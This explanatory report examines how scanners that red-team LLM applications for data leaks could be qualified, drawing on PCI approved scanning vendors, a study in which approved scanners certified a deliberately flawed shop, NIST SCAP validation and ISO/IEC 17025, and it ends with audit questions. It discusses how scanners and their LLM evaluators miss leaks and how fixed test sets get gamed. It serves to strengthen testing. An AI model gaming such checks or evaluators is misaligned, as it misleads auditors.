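The closest existing scheme in security compliance comes from the payment card industry. Businesses that take cards have to meet a data security standard, PCI DSS. Under requirement 11.3.2, they must pass external scans by an Approved Scanning Vendor, normally every quarter. The scans cover internet-facing systems such as web servers, according to PCI SSC (2024), the council that the card brands founded to maintain the standard.

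To get on the approved list, a vendor has to pass a test. PCI SSC's *Become an ASV* describes a simulated customer network with planted vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. The vendor scans it remotely and reports the flaws in the same kinds of report that a customer would get. Before the scan, a council representative plays the customer in a phone call to see whether the vendor can work out what to scan. Vendors repeat the test every year. One that fails three times may have to wait before trying again, or may lose the chance altogether.

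Approval covers the vendor's whole scan solution, which PCI SSC's *Qualification Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors* (2017, since replaced) defines as including the procedures, the reports and the way staff interpret results, as well as the software. An independent laboratory carries out the approval test. A vendor may not scan a company that it controls, that controls it, or in which it has invested, and it must tell customers in writing if they also use its security products.

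Under a similar rule, Promptfoo couldn't approve a product of its owner, OpenAI. But the rule wouldn't cover the recruitment company if its assistant merely ran on an OpenAI model, because a language model isn't a security product. A scheme for LLM scanners would need to extend the rule to that case.

PCI SSC charges $16,500 for the first test and for each yearly test after it, and $8,250 for each retest, according to its fee schedule. Five years on the list therefore costs a vendor at least $82,500, not counting staff training.

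### Approved scanners that passed a vulnerable shop

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how well this works. They built an online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which an external scanner could in principle detect, and ordered commercial scans of it in 2019. After each scan, they fixed only what the scanner required and had the shop scanned again, until it passed.

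| Scanner | On the approved list? | Price | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because the cheaper vendor used the more expensive vendor's scanning system. All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws, such as sending login details without encryption.

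Some failures were missed problems, but others happened after the scanner had detected the problem. Every scanner detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only two required a fix. A test of an LLM scanner should therefore also check that a leak above the limit produces a "fail" in the test record after the evaluator returns its label.

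Even the best scanner reported a false positive. It mistook the way the shop handled several currencies for a database vulnerability, so the researchers had to change working code to get their certificate.

Rahaman and colleagues then ran their own lightweight scanner on 1,203 real websites that took card payments, and 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. This result is weaker evidence about the scanners because the researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed an official scan, and some may not have sent their banks an adequate report.

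Six scanners are a small sample, and the council passed the paper on to the companies that run its tests, so the detection figures may not describe today's vendors. But four of the six were approved under a scheme that tests vendors on planted flaws every year, and still missed many flaws. One possible reason is that vendors learn what a fixed test contains. The council told the researchers that it constantly updates its tests to prevent this, and that it warns or removes vendors after customer complaints.

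The other likely reason is that the customer, who wants to pass, chooses and pays the scanning vendor. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a strict vendor may lose business to a lenient one. An approval scheme for LLM scanners would have the same problem unless the approving body also checked a sample of real scan reports.

### SCAP scanners and accredited laboratories

NIST's validation programme for SCAP scanners addresses an easier task. SCAP, the Security Content Automation Protocol, is a set of formats for writing configuration checklists that software can read. A checklist might require passwords of at least 14 characters, and the scanner reports whether a computer complies. A laboratory can set the minimum to 8 characters and know before running the scanner that it should report that the computer does not comply.

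**ISO/IEC 17025** is the general standard for testing laboratories. An accreditation body assesses whether a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests, but does not approve the tools it uses. The laboratory must validate methods that it developed itself or uses outside their intended scope. If it changes a validated method, it must determine whether the change affects the validation, which is similar to a change impact analysis in avionics.

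| Scheme | How the tool is tested | How often | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI scanning vendors | On a network with planted flaws | Every year | $16,500 a test | Approved scanners passed a vulnerable shop |
| NIST's SCAP validation | An accredited laboratory compares results with known settings | For each product version submitted | The laboratory's price | A correct reading of a checklist doesn't make the checklist adequate |
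| ISO/IEC 17025 | The laboratory validates its own methods and software | After relevant changes, with outside assessments at least every two years | The accreditation body's fees and the laboratory's own work | The laboratory decides how much validation is enough |

A laboratory shouldn't rely on ISO/IEC 17025's note about commercial off-the-shelf software to validate an LLM scanner, even a popular one. The note, in the standard's rules on data systems, allows laboratories to regard such software as sufficiently validated if it is in general use and they keep to its designed range. But a scanner's verdict is the measurement itself, and wide use reveals few of the cases its evaluator misses.

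Comparison between laboratories is a more useful idea from the same standard. Several laboratories could label the same 300 replies with their own evaluators, and any laboratory whose miss rate differed markedly from the others' would have to explain why.

For LLM scanners, the best arrangement would probably combine these schemes. A public body or laboratory would hold a secret, regularly renewed set of labelled replies and publish each evaluator's miss rate by category, with the version and date. The user would add replies from its own system. A single "approved" badge would be much less helpful, because it wouldn't show a buyer whether the scanner recognises leaked phone numbers or only malware.

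### The cost for small providers and volunteer projects

A vendor with 500 customers can recover a $16,500 test fee by charging each of them $33, but a volunteer project has no customers to charge. A compulsory fee of that size could therefore drive free tools out of compliance work and leave users with commercial ones that aren't necessarily better.

The company that makes the compliance claim should therefore be responsible for the scanner's qualification. A volunteer project has no obligation to provide one, but it can help a great deal by numbering its releases, announcing whenever it changes an evaluator and keeping a public list of known bugs.

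Qualifying a scanner is still a lot of work for a small provider. According to LDRA, testing the tool directly is the most thorough approach but also the slowest. At five person-hours per category, labelling ten categories takes more than a working week, not counting the time needed to collect the leaks. The simplest way to reduce the work is to make claims about fewer categories. The recruitment company needs evidence for contact details and perhaps two other categories, not for everything in garak's catalogue.

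Companies can also save work by sharing qualification material. Users of Eclipse, an open-source platform for programming tools, began a shared guide, *How-To Qualify Eclipse-Based Tools*, in 2012. It covers configuration management, quality assurance, dealings with the authority and the required records, so that each company doesn't have to start from scratch. A group of small recruitment software firms could share definitions, attack prompts and labelled replies in the same way. They would have to use invented applicants, since a collection of real leaks would itself be a data breach.

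A public test set is even cheaper, but it becomes less useful as developers adjust their evaluators to it, and the training data of hosted models may include its answers. It can still show that an evaluator is bad, but a good score needs confirmation on unpublished replies.

Fees can also reflect the size of a change, as in a separate PCI programme for payment software. PCI SSC charges $550 to accept a low-impact change, $1,650 for a high-impact one and $3,300 for a new listing. According to Foregenix's *Global Update*, version 2.0 of that programme's standard lets vendors cover minor updates that don't affect security with a version number such as "1.0.x", without registering each one. A scheme for LLM scanners could copy this for report layouts and display bug fixes. It should still require vendors to register changes to an evaluator's prompt, because changing a few words can alter many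 labels.

### Questions for an auditor

An auditor who receives a scan report rarely has time to repeat the scan. These questions need only the report, the full log and the qualification record:

1. **What exact sentence does this result support?**
2. **What other testing did the company cancel or reduce because of the scan?** The answer determines the tier.
3. **Do the versions and settings in the log match those in the qualification record?** Compare the files, not the summaries.
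4. **Who supplies the evaluator model, and when did someone last run the labelled set?** For a hosted model, a date months before the scan is too old.
5. **Did the labelled replies come from this system, with its current model?**
6. **How many truly successful attacks did people label, and how many did the evaluator miss?** "It was 95% accurate" doesn't answer this.
7. **How many planned attempts ended without a score, and how did the company count them?**
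8. **Which probes are newer than the qualification, and does the headline figure include their passes?**
9. **Who could change the grading guidance or the labels, and what did they change after seeing the results?**
10. **Which attack routes did the scan leave out, and does the claim say so?**
11. **May I choose 20 of the passed replies and read them now?** If the company kept only the hit log, it can't produce them.
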